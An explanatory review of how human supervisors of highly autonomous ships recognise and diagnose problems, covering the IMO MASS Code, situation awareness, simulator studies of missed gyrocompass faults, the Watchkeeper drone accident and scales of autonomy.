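# Human supervision of highly autonomous ships: what shapes problem recognition and information needs

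## Highly autonomous ships and the people who supervise them

A highly autonomous ship runs most of its functions without human action but still depends on people for some decisions. Its computers may keep it on a planned route, steer it clear of other traffic and monitor the engines for most of a voyage. When something happens that they cannot handle, a human supervisor has to work out what is wrong and deal with it. The supervisor may be the master (the captain), a member of a small crew aboard, or an operator in a remote operation centre. A remote operation centre is a control room, usually ashore, from which people monitor or control one or more ships.

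The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for shipping safety, uses the wider term "maritime autonomous surface ship" (MASS). IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a MASS as "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". This covers both a crewed ship with a single remotely operated function and a ship with nobody aboard. To qualify, a ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces work the crew aboard would otherwise do, so more automation alone is not enough.

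### What the automation does and who still decides

IMO applies the word "autonomous" to processes and equipment, one function at a time. A function is autonomous if a system can, under specified conditions, determine the control actions without human intervention. "Control action" covers acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. A ship can therefore be autonomous in collision avoidance and conventional in the engine room, and the arrangement can change between harbour and open sea. Researchers grade such arrangements on scales of autonomy, but it is usually more useful to ask which tasks the system does and which people do.

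For navigation, IMO distinguishes voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and the execution and monitoring of the route. Software may take on any or all of these. A navigation system that receives a voyage plan should not be able to use it, or any change to it, until the master has checked and approved it. Once the ship is under way, the system must follow the same collision regulations that apply to every other ship, and its avoiding action should not create a new intolerable risk.

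Machinery faults may be harder to notice on a MASS because nobody may be near enough to hear a bearing fail. The engines and electrical systems should keep the autonomous functions running in normal operation and in emergencies, tolerate the loss of the link to shore, and include some means of detecting malfunctions. Some systems suggest actions and leave the decision to a person. For instance, the stability control system should be able to suggest a change of speed or course when the ship's motions in heavy seas become excessive.

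Where the supervisor sits has varied from project to project. *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) described a plan by MUNIN, a European research project, for a centre staffed by operators, engineers, captains and a supervisor, in which one operator could watch six unmanned ships. It also reported that the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship, was scheduled to sail unmanned in 2019 and to be capable of full autonomy from 2020. Such dates were optimistic for the industry as a whole. In May 2026, IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) still described the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with a growing number in trials. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project, for example, has run trials with four vessels and two remote centres.

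One human remains responsible for an autonomous ship at any given time. According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, an earlier IMO review had left open what "master" and "crew" would mean on a remotely controlled or fully autonomous ship. The MASS Code now clarifies the master's role. Every MASS should have a human master in every mode of operation, and only one at a time, though several may succeed one another during a voyage. The master may work from a remote operation centre only when no one is aboard. Otherwise the master should be aboard too, though remote operators can still run individual functions of the ship. *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, by the ship certifier DNV, therefore treats the vessel, the remote centre, the digital link and the people as one operating system whose parts all affect safety.

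### The MASS Code in late 2026

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session, held from 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships. It is non-mandatory and uses "should" throughout, so its effect depends largely on how far each government builds its provisions into national approvals and certificates.

The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). A working group is then due to draw up a framework for an "experience-building phase", a period of collecting evidence on how the Code works in practice. The group had hoped to start on this in May but ran out of time. Work on a mandatory code is to follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested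 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

The same report records a decision that bears directly on supervisors. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction to the Code, and the committee put the matter off to the experience-building phase. What the Code does contain is a fairly demanding list of things that the people in charge must be able to do:

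- The master should have the means to intervene when necessary, whatever the mode of operation, and should receive alerts at all times.
- The override for the navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate in effect.
- Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility.
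- They should also "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task.

IMO does not specify how many seconds or minutes count as "ample time". Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, a scholar of the law of the sea, sees the main danger as what he calls a capability gap, in which a company makes a master responsible without providing the information, time, authority and means to fulfil that responsibility. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, he proposes that the experience-building phase test degraded connections, competing alerts from several ships and overrides under time pressure. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than uneventful voyages.

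His point also has a psychological side. A company can install an override button and a surveyor can check that it works, but being "always prepared" is a state of mind that is hard to keep up beside a machine that rarely needs help. Drawing on earlier research on automation, Ramos and colleagues point out that people tend to notice changes less when another agent, whether a machine or a colleague, makes them. An immediate override is of little use if the supervisor has not realised it is needed.

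### Supervisory control and situation awareness

Supervising a highly autonomous ship is a form of supervisory control, a term much older than such ships. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run under automatic control. A ship's supervisor sets a goal, such as a route with limits on speed and on distance from other traffic, then monitors the automation as it works towards that goal and corrects it. Supervisors get much less feedback than officers who steer by hand, who get it constantly from each small correction. A supervisor may go for hours without doing anything that would reveal a mistaken idea of what the ship is doing.

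The supervisor needs situation awareness (IMO writes "situational") to correct the automation at the right moment. According to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, human factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined the concept in a 1995 paper in the journal *Human Factors*. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely future status. When two ships meet, the officer has to detect the other vessel (perception), then judge whether the courses will intersect and whether a collision threatens (comprehension and projection).

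A failure at the lowest level undermines the other two, and such failures are common. Ramos and colleagues cite an aviation study in which 76% of pilots' situation awareness errors came from not perceiving information they needed, sometimes because it was unclear or nobody had provided it. They also cite a 2006 US Coast Guard report that named loss of situation awareness as a risk factor in 17 of 25 events. Neither figure comes from autonomous ships, but the aviation result is a reason for concern about remote operation, because a supervisor ashore can perceive only what the sensors pick up and the screens display.

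The MASS Code uses the same three levels in its own definition. IMO sets a similar standard for software, under which an autonomous navigation system should perceive its surroundings, process what it perceives and predict what comes next. A highly autonomous ship therefore has at least two continually updated pictures of the situation, one in the computer and one in the supervisor's head, and they may not match.

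### Problems in which nothing has broken

A complex emergent problem is an unplanned problem that arises from several interacting causes, changes as it develops and has no ready procedure. The nearest official term is "systemic failure", in which IMO includes unforeseen interactions or dependencies among the elements of a system, as distinct from the malfunction of one component. Many faults at sea are simple to describe. For example, when a pump stops, an alarm shows which pump it is and the crew follows a procedure.

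In a hypothetical example, a cargo ship is passing through a narrow channel with a current across it. The collision avoidance system slows the ship to let a ferry cross. The ship needs less electricity at the lower speed, so the power management system shuts down one of two generators to save fuel. The rudder is also less effective at low speed, so the steering system tries to start the bow thruster, a propeller that pushes the bow sideways and draws a lot of power. The power management system blocks the thruster until the second generator is running again, because starting such a large load on one generator could black out the ship. Each system is working as intended, but meanwhile the current is carrying the ship towards the shallow side of the channel.

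No component in this scenario is faulty, and every system has stayed within its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can operate as intended. IMO wants an alert when a critical system leaves that range, so this situation would not trigger one. The first alarm would probably be for drifting off the planned track, which is only a symptom of the problem. Slowing down further, the obvious precaution, would make matters worse because it would make the rudder even less effective.

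The example also shows why the design still includes people. IMO expects a MASS that can no longer stay within its operational limits to enter a fallback state, a predefined condition of lower risk such as slowing or holding position. Designers choose fallback states for the failures and conditions they anticipate, so the prepared response may not fit a dangerous combination that nobody anticipated. In this channel, the ship cannot hold its position without the thruster it is waiting for, so someone has to improvise.

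### Four steps from surprise to action

It helps to divide what the supervisor does into four steps, here applied to the ship in the channel.

1. Recognise. The supervisor realises that the situation has departed from what he or she expected and needs attention. At this stage the cause may be unknown: the ship is simply too far to one side.
2. Diagnose. The supervisor finds out what is producing the departure. Here that means connecting the low speed, the stopped generator and the blocked thruster, which may well appear on three different displays.
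3. Decide. The supervisor chooses a response, such as adding speed to regain steering once the ferry is clear, and judges whether enough time and water remain for it to work.
4. Act. The supervisor gives the command or takes control, and then checks that the ship responds.

The division is convenient, but real episodes do not always follow it. A supervisor may act before knowing the cause, to gain time, and learn the cause from how the ship reacts. Other schemes divide the work differently, such as one published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) that splits supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. In that scheme, recognition is part of monitoring, and deciding and acting together make up intervening. Recognition is kept separate here because a display can show information for ten minutes before anyone realizes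 that something is wrong.

The four steps also closely resemble the four parts of IMO's "control action", which IMO allows either a human or a computer to perform. The steps can therefore be divided between people and software. Software may raise the alarm and leave the diagnosis to a person, or it may diagnose the problem, recommend a response and wait for approval. The division determines which work is left to the supervisor, and this is often the work that the designers found hardest to automate.

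### Context factors

Whether a supervisor manages all four steps depends on more than skill. Human reliability analysis, a branch of risk analysis that models and estimates human error, has addressed this since its first formal method appeared in 1963. Its practitioners assume that human performance depends on the conditions of the work, which they call performance-influencing (or performance-shaping) factors. Each factor can improve or degrade performance relative to a baseline. SPAR-H, a widely known method, has eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, interface design, fitness for duty, and work processes.

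Some methods, SPAR-H among them, use the factors as multipliers. In simplified form,

P = P₀ × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

where P₀ is the baseline probability of an error in the task and each f is the effect of one factor. Suppose the baseline is 1 in 1,000. If a shortage of time multiplies it by ten and a poor display doubles it, the result is 1 in 50. Other methods represent the factors as a network of probabilities, in which one factor can influence another.

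The calculations are less settled than they look. Ramos and colleagues found no standard set of factors across the methods. Critics they cite point out that the factors' definitions overlap, so an analyst can count the same influence twice, and that some factors cannot be measured. Most of the methods come from nuclear power plants, so a factor with a known effect in a reactor control room may have a different effect, or none, on someone supervising six ships.

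A context factor is a feature of the ship, the task or the organisation that makes good human performance more or less likely. Five of these factors matter most for highly autonomous ships.

- The level of autonomy is how much of a function the automation performs and how far a person must watch or approve it.
- Remote operation puts the supervisor somewhere other than on the ship.
- Transitions between operating modes include every occasion on which control passes between the automation and a person.
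- Collaboration between crew and automation concerns how the two share the work when few people are aboard.
- Uncertainty may concern the ship, its surroundings or the automation itself.

These factors are untidy by the standards of reliability analysis, because they overlap and each contains several of the older factors. A supervisor ashore also works at some level of autonomy, and a weak data link adds uncertainty about the ship. Moving a person ashore, for example, changes the display, the workload and the time available together. It would therefore be a mistake to give each factor a multiplier and calculate a product. They are better used as questions to ask of the evidence, while checking what else changed in an experiment when the factor of interest changed.

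### What counts as good performance

Studies of supervisors measure five main things, which can give different results. Detection is whether the person noticed the problem. Response time runs from a starting point, such as the onset of the problem or the first alarm, to the person's first action, and the choice of starting point can change the result considerably. Correctness of diagnosis is whether the person identified the cause. The outcome is what happened to the ship, such as whether it ran aground or how close it came to another vessel. Workload is the effort the task demanded.

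In the channel, a supervisor who slows the ship within five seconds of the alarm has an excellent response time but makes the drift worse. Another might misread the cause, speed up as a result and avoid harm. A study would favour the first supervisor if it reported only response times, and the second if it reported only outcomes.

Workload needs particular care because both too little and too much work can impair performance. Ramos and colleagues note that performance improves as people receive more information, up to a point, and then declines rapidly. They also cite a 1975 study of a simulated radar control task, in which participants who found the work boring and monotonous became significantly slower to respond, while those who did not find it monotonous became faster. A supervisor on a quiet watch can be rested and still respond slowly to an alarm.

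## How supervisors recognise and diagnose a problem

Whether supervisors notice a problem depends heavily on what they expect. A thruster running at 60% power would seem normal in a strong wind but odd in a flat calm. In 1976, the psychologist Ulric Neisser made this idea part of a general account of perception called the perceptual cycle model. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues apply the model to people who control uncrewed vehicles remotely.

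The model has three parts. The world is the information available to the person at that moment. A schema is a mental template, built from past experience, of how a situation of this kind normally goes. Action is whatever the person does next, including choosing which screen to look at. Information from the world triggers a schema, the schema guides the action, and the action changes what information the person gets next. As a situation develops, people repeat this cycle many times, sometimes adjusting or replacing the schema. They can also skip part of the cycle. For example, a trained pilot who sees that it is time to land may start the checklist without first working out what kind of situation this is.

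### From expectation to explanation

The earlier example of the ship in the channel shows how recognition runs through the cycle. The supervisor knows that the ship is slowing for a ferry and expects it to stay near its planned track. This expectation directs the supervisor's attention to the ferry, which is the sensible thing to watch. Meanwhile, the current pushes the ship sideways, and its position on the chart display moves slowly away from the planned track. This cue conflicts with the expectation, but nobody has looked at it yet.

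Suppose the supervisor glances at the chart and notices a problem. They then search for more cues, and where they look depends on which explanations come to mind. A supervisor who suspects the steering will check the rudder and find it working. Only one who wonders why the bow thruster is idle will open the power display and find the stopped generator. Each finding supports, changes or rules out an explanation, until one explanation accounts for the cues well enough to act on.

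The process can fail at any of these points. Settling on an explanation too early is particularly problematic because the supervisor then interprets later cues to fit it. For example, a supervisor who notices the drift and attributes it to a slightly stronger current than forecast stops looking for other causes.

### A crew that misread its aircraft

Something similar happened on 13 June 2018 at West Wales Airport, where a British crew was training with a Watchkeeper, an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft. The crew sat in a ground control station, where the first pilot watched the aircraft's systems and the second watched its video. An automatic system lands the Watchkeeper and shows each stage on a display. If the system does not detect contact with the ground within a set period, it abandons the landing and the aircraft climbs away for another attempt.

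Lynch and colleagues reconstruct the Watchkeeper accident as repeated passes through the perceptual cycle. The pilots began with the schema of an ordinary crosswind landing. Gusts had reached 15 knots, but the aircraft was following the centreline and the display showed each stage as expected. The aircraft then touched down too far along the runway and drifted to the right. Air traffic control reported the touchdown, which normally meant that the aircraft had landed. The drift did not lead the pilots to question this, because the aircraft had drifted on earlier landings at this airport. When the video showed grass, the crew concluded that the aircraft had landed and run off the runway.

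The landing system had not sensed the ground, had abandoned the landing and was taking the aircraft back up. An alert appeared on the display, but nobody saw it. Four seconds later the first pilot manually commanded an abort, but the aircraft did not respond because it was already aborting. The crew knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper loses speed much faster on grass, and believed they had to stop the engine quickly. Two seconds after the abort command, the first pilot cut the engine. The aircraft fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

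Lynch and colleagues also drew a second cycle showing what should have happened. After the touchdown call, a pilot should have expected the display to move on to "ground contact" and then "free roll". A pilot looking for those words would have seen the abort alert instead, along with an altitude and climb rate that showed the aircraft was going up, but the crew was not checking that screen.

The video was more compelling than the display but less reliable than it looked. The second pilot had turned the camera backwards before landing, a standard precaution against insects and debris, which may be why they first called the drift as left instead of right. The grass in the picture also appeared stationary. The alert was inconspicuous, and a sound might have helped. Training had not prepared the crew either. The simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the real system had 760 possible failures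 and alerts. The simulator also could not combine a missed ground contact with a runway departure and a video picture.

Much of this also applies to ships. Remote operators, at sea or ashore, depend on sensors and screens, and designs for crewless ships also include cameras. Lynch and colleagues cite work on a control interface for uncrewed vessels in which the rear camera view could distract operators from visual tasks. On ships with several automatic modes, people can also make mode errors, acting on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing.

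The timing of the West Wales emergency may not apply to ships. That emergency lasted six seconds. Ships are slower and move in only two dimensions, so a supervisor will often have time to look at a second screen. But a heavy ship responds slowly, so its supervisor has to decide earlier, possibly while the cues are still faint.

This is one accident, reconstructed in hindsight from an official report and discussions with four specialists. The perceptual cycle organises the events well, but it could probably do the same for almost any accident, so the case illustrates the model better than it tests it.

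### Recognising a problem without knowing its cause

The Watchkeeper crew knew that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. Operators can also save a ship without diagnosing the problem. The best maritime evidence comes from dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls a ship's propellers and thrusters to hold it in place, for example beside an oil platform. Dynamic positioning operators already do much the same job as the supervisor of a highly autonomous ship.

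Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, interviewed 13 of these operators, who had an average of 13 years' experience in the role. They recalled 24 critical incidents, meaning unplanned and non-routine events in which it was still possible to avoid an accident. The researchers then worked out what each operator had understood before the situation escalated:

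- In 10 incidents the operator had identified the initiating event, such as a change in the weather or a fault in the power system.
- In 19 the operator had realised that there was a problem.
- In only five had the operator expected a critical incident.

In nine incidents, therefore, the operator knew that something was wrong without having identified what started it. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as 10, but nine is the count in the results and fits the other totals.)

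Øvergård and colleagues treat this as a puzzle for the three-level account of situation awareness, because the operators seemed to reach comprehension without perception. A simpler reading, which the researchers partly concede, is that the operators had perceived something, such as the ship leaving its position, but not the event behind it. Identifying that event is closer to diagnosis than to perception, so on this reading the interviews show that operators recognised a problem before they diagnosed it.

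To recognise a problem, a supervisor only has to compare what the ship is doing with what it should be doing. To diagnose it, the supervisor must work backwards from a symptom to its cause, and one symptom can have many causes. A ship drifting off position may have met a gust, lost a thruster or received a false position from a sensor. Telling these apart requires knowledge of how the ship's systems fit together. One operator knew his vessel's history and design so well that he could pinpoint the problem just from a change in revolutions on the thruster screen.

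Diagnosis also takes time. In *The sea within*, Roberts (2019) interviewed 20 masters and chief engineers from the Australian offshore industry about critical events, and some described working through a fault patiently. When the blades of a propeller stuck, one chief engineer narrowed down the fault by mentally dividing the system into the hydraulic controls and the piston in the hub. Another worked eighteen hours a day for three days, because nobody could restart anything until the engineers had proved what was happening. A master who lost power while towing an oil rig could not wait for a diagnosis, because the rig would have run the ship over. The master asked for whatever the crew could restore first, whether that was two engines, one engine or just the gill jet, a directional jet meant for manoeuvring.

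An operator can sometimes follow a procedure for a while instead of diagnosing the problem. In 18 of the 24 dynamic positioning incidents, the operator followed a set procedure. In three more, the operator found a more efficient response within the rules, and in the remaining three, the operator deliberately broke the rules. All 24 ended without an accident, but the study included only incidents that the operator had recovered, so it cannot show how often acting without a diagnosis goes wrong. In the channel, for example, the standard precaution of slowing down would make matters worse.

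### Alarms, slow drift and false readings

How easily a supervisor recognises a problem depends partly on the kind of fault. The easiest faults to recognise are those that cross a preset limit and trigger an alarm. The supervisor does not have to spot these unaided, but still has to notice the alarm and take it seriously. Frequent false alarms make supervisors less likely to do so.

Gradual drift is harder. Each reading differs only slightly from the one before, and none may cross a limit until late.

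A problem is even harder to recognise when the automation works from a false reading and indicates that everything is normal. An autopilot with a faulty compass can steer the ship off course while its measurements show a perfect course, and every display that uses the same compass will show the same false heading. The supervisor can find the error only by checking against an independent source, such as a second sensor, the position of another ship or the view from the window.

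Chan (2024), in *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, compared two faults in a bridge simulator with 50 cadets and officers. In 20-minute exercises, each participant kept watch alone on a bulk carrier under autopilot, with paperwork to do. In one exercise, the rudder shifted 7.5 degrees to starboard and the turn indicator froze, but the radar and the moving stars showed the ship turning. In another, the gyrocompass that supplied the autopilot's heading drifted by 3 degrees a minute. The autopilot followed it, so the ship turned while the heading display and the radar continued to show due north. The remaining clues were the clicking of the magnetic compass, the positions of nearby ships and a backup gyrocompass. In both exercises, an off-track alarm sounded if the participant did nothing.

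A second experiment used only the gyrocompass fault. Its 60 participants, half of them qualified officers and half cadets, all had at least 12 months at sea. The exercise lasted 30 minutes, the ship was a very large container vessel, and the compass drifted by 1 degree a minute. The electronic chart showed the true heading and so contradicted the radar. Chan recorded when people reacted to each fault:

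| Participant reacted | Rudder fault (50 people) | Gyrocompass drift, 3° a minute (same 50 people) | Gyrocompass drift, 1° a minute (60 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the off-track alarm | 52% | 16% | 15% |
| Only after the alarm | 38% | 14% | 15% |
| Never | 10% | 70% | 70% |

The alarm helped much less with the compass drift than with the rudder fault. Of the 24 people who had not reacted to the rudder fault by the time the alarm sounded, 19 reacted afterwards. Of the 42 who had not reacted to the first compass drift, only seven reacted after the alarm, although they had about four minutes left. Chan observed that most participants looked only briefly at the radar and trusted the autopilot. An off-track alarm is easy to dismiss when the heading display shows the ship on course.

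Chan presents this as a contrast between mechanical faults and automation faults. The exercises also differed in light, traffic and how soon the ship left its track, so a safer conclusion is that people often miss a fault when the main displays hide it. People may well miss more faults on real watches, because these last about four hours and people in a simulator are probably more alert than usual.

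Fewer people diagnosed the problem than recognised it. In the second experiment, 18 of the 60 participants recognised the drift, eight switched the autopilot to the backup gyrocompass, and three of those eight also asked for a test of the steering gear. Chan counts only these three as having diagnosed the fault. This standard is strict, since switching compasses suggests a fair idea of the cause, but eight would still be a small share of the participants.

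The people who missed the drift were not obviously less attentive than those who noticed it. After the exercise, they scored slightly higher on questions about their own ship, the nearby traffic and the alarms, although the difference was not statistically significant. The amount of paperwork people completed did not predict whether they noticed the drift either. A supervisor can apparently absorb most of what the displays show without considering that one of them is wrong.

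Supervisors can also miss changes on accurate displays if they have been looking elsewhere. People often fail to see even large changes when their attention is limited, which psychologists call change blindness, and they greatly overestimate their ability to spot them. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, studied this problem with 22 students in a simple dynamic positioning simulation. The students monitored nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, ranging from "OK" to "detach". In half of the scenarios, they spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task.

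The interruption cut correct responses from 80% to 58%, and the average time for a correct response rose from about 15 seconds to 26. The researchers then added arrows beside values that had changed significantly. With the arrows, interrupted students got 78% right but still took 24 seconds on average. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed people what had changed but did not help them remember what they had been doing. The arrows did not help students who had not been away from the display. All the participants were novices, so experienced operators might behave differently. Arrows of this kind would also not have revealed Chan's gyrocompass fault, because the heading on the display stayed the same while the ship turned.

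### Experience and training

Evidence that experienced officers recognise and diagnose problems better than cadets is mixed. In Chan's first experiment, every qualified officer reacted to the rudder fault, but half of the second and third officers missed the compass drift. In the second experiment, officers did better than cadets overall, but the difference was not statistically significant among people who had received the same training. Each of those groups had only 15 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

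Training made a clearer difference. Before the second experiment, each participant watched one of two five-minute videos. The technical video covered autopilots, electronic charts and radar. The behavioural video explained situation awareness, complacency and automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system over one's own judgement. Of the 30 people who saw the behavioural video, 15 recognised the drift, compared with three of the 30 who saw the technical video. Cadets with behavioural training did not differ significantly from qualified officers with technical training.

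*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (Chan et al., 2025) reports the same results as the thesis, so the two are one piece of evidence. Chan and colleagues argue that maritime colleges should teach officers how to manage their own attention and judgement as well as how to operate equipment.

That is a large effect for five minutes of teaching, but people who have just watched a video on complacency may guess that the automation is about to fail. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the material was fresh in participants' minds and recommend testing people an hour, a day or a week later. The experiment also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much of the difference arose because the behavioural video improved performance and how much because the technical video, which emphasised what the equipment can do, made people more trusting. Neither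 video helped much with diagnosis, as two people in the behavioural group and one in the technical group met the standard.

### What engineers hear, feel and smell

The simulator tests relied mostly on sight. Aboard a real ship, the first sign of a fault often comes through another sense. Christiansen (2025), in *Human Expertise as Technology*, asked three Norwegian chief engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, about faults that they had detected when the ship's monitoring system had not. They described several kinds of cue:

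- Sound gave away a faulty gearbox bearing, a missing tooth on a thruster gear, a faulty air compressor and a faulty inlet valve in a diesel engine.
- Heat coming from a thruster compartment revealed an overload caused by a worn or faulty bearing.
- Vibration and motion alerted a chief engineer far from the engine as the ship approached port. It "didn't feel right", and he realised that the speed was much too high. The speed regulator had stuck at full throttle. He telephoned the bridge seconds before the officer there noticed.
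- The force needed to open the engine room door depends on the air pressure inside, so an unusual feel could mean that a fan had failed or was running backwards.
- Smell revealed small leaks of coolant and fuel. The monitoring system almost never detected the fuel leaks.

The engineers' accounts followed a common pattern that fits the perceptual cycle fairly well. A change makes the engineer curious. He tries to get a clearer signal, consults colleagues if he can, and asks what he is dealing with and how it works. He then decides whether it is harmless and whether to act now, later or not at all. Recognising a problem well does not guarantee a good decision. In three of the four cases involving sound, the crew intervened and greatly reduced the damage. In the inlet valve case, the chief engineer chose not to intervene, and the engine broke down completely.

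Christiansen condenses the conditions for noticing such faults into a formula. For sound it is

V = Q × ΔS/Δt

where V is the value of the detection function (higher means that detection is more likely), Q is the observer's relative experience, and ΔS/Δt is how fast the spectrum of the sound changes over time. The formula is a suggestion based on the interviews, and it still needs practical testing. It does capture why gradual drift is a problem for the ears as well as the eyes: when the change is slow enough, V is close to zero even for an expert. A microphone connected to a computer could do some of the same work, but an engine sounds different at different speeds and loads, so the software would have to compare recordings made under similar conditions.

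Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't fully put it into words. A chief engineer Roberts interviewed described a gut feeling that something would go wrong on a particular boat, and another participant called it "spidey sense". Roberts argues that experienced seafarers make sense of events with their bodies as well as their minds, largely unconsciously.

These accounts call for some caution because people remember the hunches that came true. Christiansen's three engineers all now teach marine engineering and may be more methodical than most. Still, someone can confirm a worn bearing or a missing gear tooth by opening the machine. A supervisor ashore would lose the cues behind these hunches unless the ship had sensors to replace them.

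The engineers in Christiansen's study said that even an expert needs time aboard a particular ship to learn what is normal there. They also thought nobody should stay on the same ship for more than three years, because people become too comfortable.

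## How the level of autonomy changes the supervisor's task

Engineers learn how a ship sounds and feels when it is running normally by working on it. When automation takes over part of that work, they get less practice, and so do officers on the bridge. A higher level of autonomy therefore changes what supervisors know as well as what they do.

### Four degrees and six levels

The best-known scale for ships comes from IMO, which drew it up for a review of how existing rules would apply to MASS. It has four degrees:

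1. The ship has automated processes and decision support. Seafarers aboard operate and control it, though some operations may run unsupervised at times.
2. People control the ship from another location, with seafarers aboard.
3. People control the ship from another location, with no seafarers aboard.
4. The ship is fully autonomous, and its operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

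The scale mixes how much the automation does with where the people are. Moving from the second degree to the third removes the crew but need not change the automation. An operator who steers a third-degree ship from shore by joystick must pay constant attention, while the officer of a first-degree ship on autopilot in mid-ocean may have little to do. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, argue that location does not belong in a definition of autonomy because it only changes how long a person needs to respond. The degrees are also not mandatory. According to *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, published by the insurer West P&I, IMO never intended them for classifying conventional ships in service.

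Other organisations use different scales. Lloyd's Register has seven levels, DNV has five for navigation, and a much-cited scale from 1978 has ten, so "level 4" means little without the name of the scale.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, adapted the six levels that SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes for cars. Their paper, from the British consultancy BMT, concerns warships on which a small crew makes the key decisions and the vessel largely runs itself. The original scale deals with steering and speed, which suits a helmsman but few other people aboard, so they reworded it to fit any task:

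| Level | Who is in control | What the automation does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Gives alerts and information | The whole task |
| 1 | Person | Manages minor elements | Most of the task |
| 2 | Person | Manages significant elements | Control of the task, with substantial help |
| 3 | Automation | Runs the task | Monitoring |
| 4 | Automation | Runs the task alone in selected environments | Taking over outside those environments |
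| 5 | Automation | Runs the task alone in all environments | Nothing |

The supervisor's job changes most between levels 2 and 3, where control passes to the automation. Frizell and Weir's level 3 is more demanding than level 3 of SAE's road standard because the person has to monitor throughout. An SAE level 3 driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals.

### One ship, several levels

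Frizell and Weir see no use in giving a whole ship one autonomy level unless it is entirely autonomous, because its systems will differ in how autonomous they are. In the channel example, the power management system shut down a generator without anyone's approval, but the voyage plan still needed the master's approval, so a single level for the ship would be wrong for at least one of them.

Shahbakhsh (2026) makes a similar complaint about IMO's four degrees in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*. He adds that a ship's operating arrangement can change during a voyage with the traffic, the weather or the data link. The MASS Code does not use the degrees. IMO instead asks for a description of each mode of operation, stating which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether people or software perform them, and who or what supervises them and from where.

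DNV applies the same idea in its class notations, codes that record the standards a ship meets. For example, a ship with the notations AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC) navigates with decision support in some parts of the voyage and supervised autonomy in others, and its machinery is under remote control. "HC" stands for hybrid control, in which both the crew and operators elsewhere can run the ship.

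Even a single piece of equipment may have no fixed level of autonomy. Rødseth and Wennersberg give the example of an ordinary autopilot. If the officer knows that the way ahead will stay clear for long enough, the autopilot can sail the ship without supervision. Among obstacles, the officer must keep judging whether it is still safe. If the owner adds a radar that warns of danger early enough, the officer can again do something else until the alert sounds. The autopilot works the same way in all three cases, but the officer is free in the first, watches constantly in the second and is on call in the third. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore treat autonomy as either present or absent under given conditions.

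The level of autonomy also depends on how broadly the task is defined. An autopilot may hold a heading entirely by itself, but that is a small part of getting safely through a channel. Frizell and Weir warn that defining the task too narrowly can hide work that still needs a practised and well-informed person.

### How people fall out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when they have not been following a process and so lack the understanding to control it. At higher levels of autonomy, this begins when people interact less with the ship and lose the constant feedback of steering by hand. In the perceptual cycle, people's actions determine what information they get next, so a person who does nothing gets only what the displays happen to show.

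Situation awareness then weakens. Someone called to the ship in the channel would have to find out where the ferry is, why the ship is moving slowly and which generator is running. An officer who had slowed the ship by hand would already know the first two. Frizell and Weir note that rebuilding this awareness takes time, and that how long depends on the person's experience and state of mind and on how complex or unfamiliar the situation is.

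Skill fades more slowly, over months or years. Suppose an officer handles ten close encounters with other ships a week, and new software then takes over 95% of them. The officer is left with one every two weeks, and it will be harder than average because the software could not resolve it.

If software handles the easy cases, supervisors will fail in a larger share of the cases left to them, even if they have lost no skill. Anyone who measures supervisors' performance needs to allow for this, because the ship could become safer overall while its supervisors appeared to get worse.

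Direct evidence from ships for this reasoning is limited. Most participants in Chan's simulator study missed the drifting gyrocompass, but the study had no group steering by hand, so it is unknown how many would have noticed the drift without the automation. Experiments in which people monitor for 5 or 30 minutes before taking over can test for loss of awareness but are far too short to test for loss of skill.

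### The case against monitoring and standing by

Frizell and Weir conclude that designers should avoid levels 3 and 4 wherever possible. They start from the Fitts list, a 1951 comparison of what people and machines do well, which they consider still broadly right. According to the list, people are better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines are better at repetitive work and quick, precise responses. Watching a machine do repetitive work makes poor use of a person's strengths, and Frizell and Weir accept it only for short tasks, such as parking a car, during which a driver can stay engaged.

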